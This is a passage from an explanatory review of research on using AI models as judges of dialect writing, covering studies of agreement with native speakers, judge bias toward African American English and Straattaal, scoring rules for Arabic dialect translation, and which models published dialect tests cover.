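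The most direct attempt to grade dialect writing this way is in an appendix to *DialectLLM*. Models replied in a named dialect, and separate judges, all based on Claude Sonnet 4, checked the spelling, vocabulary and grammar against the linguists' ratings. The researchers call the method "suboptimal" because models know too little about dialects and make errors even on yes-or-no questions. The judges could abstain if a reply contained nothing relevant, and abstentions didn't count. Small models asked for Philippine English sometimes answered in Tagalog or wrote repetitive nonsense, and the judges abstained instead of failing them. The researchers therefore treat the scores only as a rough comparison between models.

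Whitehouse and colleagues compared AI judges with people more systematically. Native speakers rated 6,423 pairs of replies for fluency, tone, fit with local culture and local facts. GPT-4.1 matched the speakers' verdict, including ties, in 42 percent of pairs when it scored each reply separately and 59 percent when it saw both together. Detailed criteria helped most when the AI judges scored replies separately.

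Kondapally and colleagues found that side-by-side judging generally amplifies bias when one text is in AAE and the other is in standard English. *MENLO*, by contrast, compared two replies to the same prompt in the same variety. A developer can use side-by-side judging for two AAE replies, but should not let a model choose between an AAE reply and a standard English one.

*MENLO* also shows that an automatic judge can rate a model's improvement from training higher than people do. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, using a judge they had built. A second, stronger judge and a group of human raters then compared the old and new versions in ten languages on a five-point scale. The stronger judge rated the new version 0.86 points better, while the human raters put the improvement at 0.36 points. The human raters preferred the old version in 35 percent of comparisons, and the stronger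 judge preferred it in 10 percent. Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that automatic judges lean toward a "stylistic caricature" of native writing. They didn't test that explanation, but if it is right, training against such a judge would produce the caricature that a dialect test is meant to catch.

*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (R'baiti, Hmamouche and colleagues, October 2026) supports using a model to check whether a reply has preserved a known meaning, but it doesn't show that the model can tell good Moroccan Arabic from bad. In the study, 19 systems translated Moroccan idioms, metaphors and proverbs into English, and three native speakers and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 380 of the translations. Gemini's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the speakers' average, although the speakers agreed with each other only moderately (an alpha of 0.57). But Gemini was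 grading English and had been given the correct translation. The systems also ranged from very weak to strong, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

An automated judge can give consistent results without being accurate. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), a judge marked cultural errors in AI-written stories for five African communities. It marked largely the same passages across repeated runs, with an average F1 score of 0.78. But its score against passages marked by people, counting only exact matches, was 0.08 for Hausa and 0.07 for Xhosa. Exact matching is strict, and the human markers often disagreed with one another too, but running the same judge three times would have given a developer false confidence in its accuracy.

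*M-GATE* (2026), by contrast, found that the average score from three model judges tracked the average from three people at least as closely in languages with little training text as in major ones. But it tested grammar and translation in different languages, not dialects, where a judge's idea of correct grammar is part of the problem. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) found that most of the models tested associated Straattaal, an urban youth variety of Dutch, with stereotypes about its speakers, most strongly about social class. A judge with such associations could mark down good dialect writing or reward a stereotype.

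A scoring rule can keep a translation from earning a high score for accuracy alone. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) had GPT-5 nano award up to 50 points for accuracy and 50 for dialect. A fully accurate translation into Modern Standard Arabic could therefore still earn 50 points, as could one in excellent dialect that got the meaning wrong. *Jais 3* (2026) instead caps the overall score when a translation is mostly in the formal standard, so accuracy can't make up for silently replacing the dialect. It also caps the dialect score when the output is in the wrong dialect.

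On this evidence, a model can reasonably check whether an edit has kept every fact or whether an Arabic reply has slipped into Standard Arabic, provided that speakers grade a few hundred of the same replies and the developer publishes how often the model and the speakers agree for each dialect. The panel should still decide whether a reply mocks or talks down to someone.

### Which models the published tests cover

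Searches for dialect tests of GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4, the leading models of late 2026, turn up none. The published results cover older or smaller ones:

| Source | What it tested | Models include |
|---|---|---|
| Fleisig and colleagues | Speakers' ratings of replies in ten varieties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 |
| *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* | AAE in life stories and tweets | GPT-4o-mini, Gemma 2, Llama 3 |
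| De Timmerman and colleagues | Detecting AAE and continuing conversations | GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| *DialectLLM* | Recognising national varieties and choosing replies | Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Al Kautsar and colleagues | Conversations in spoken Arabic | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| R'baiti and colleagues | Translating Moroccan idioms into English | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kou and colleagues | Dialect features in replies | GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

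The table gives feature counts for the newest chatbots but no ratings for condescension or mockery. A developer also can't assume that a new model behaves like its predecessor, since even models from the same period differed widely in which features they overused. Each release needs its own test, with some prompts kept private so they don't end up in the next model's training data.
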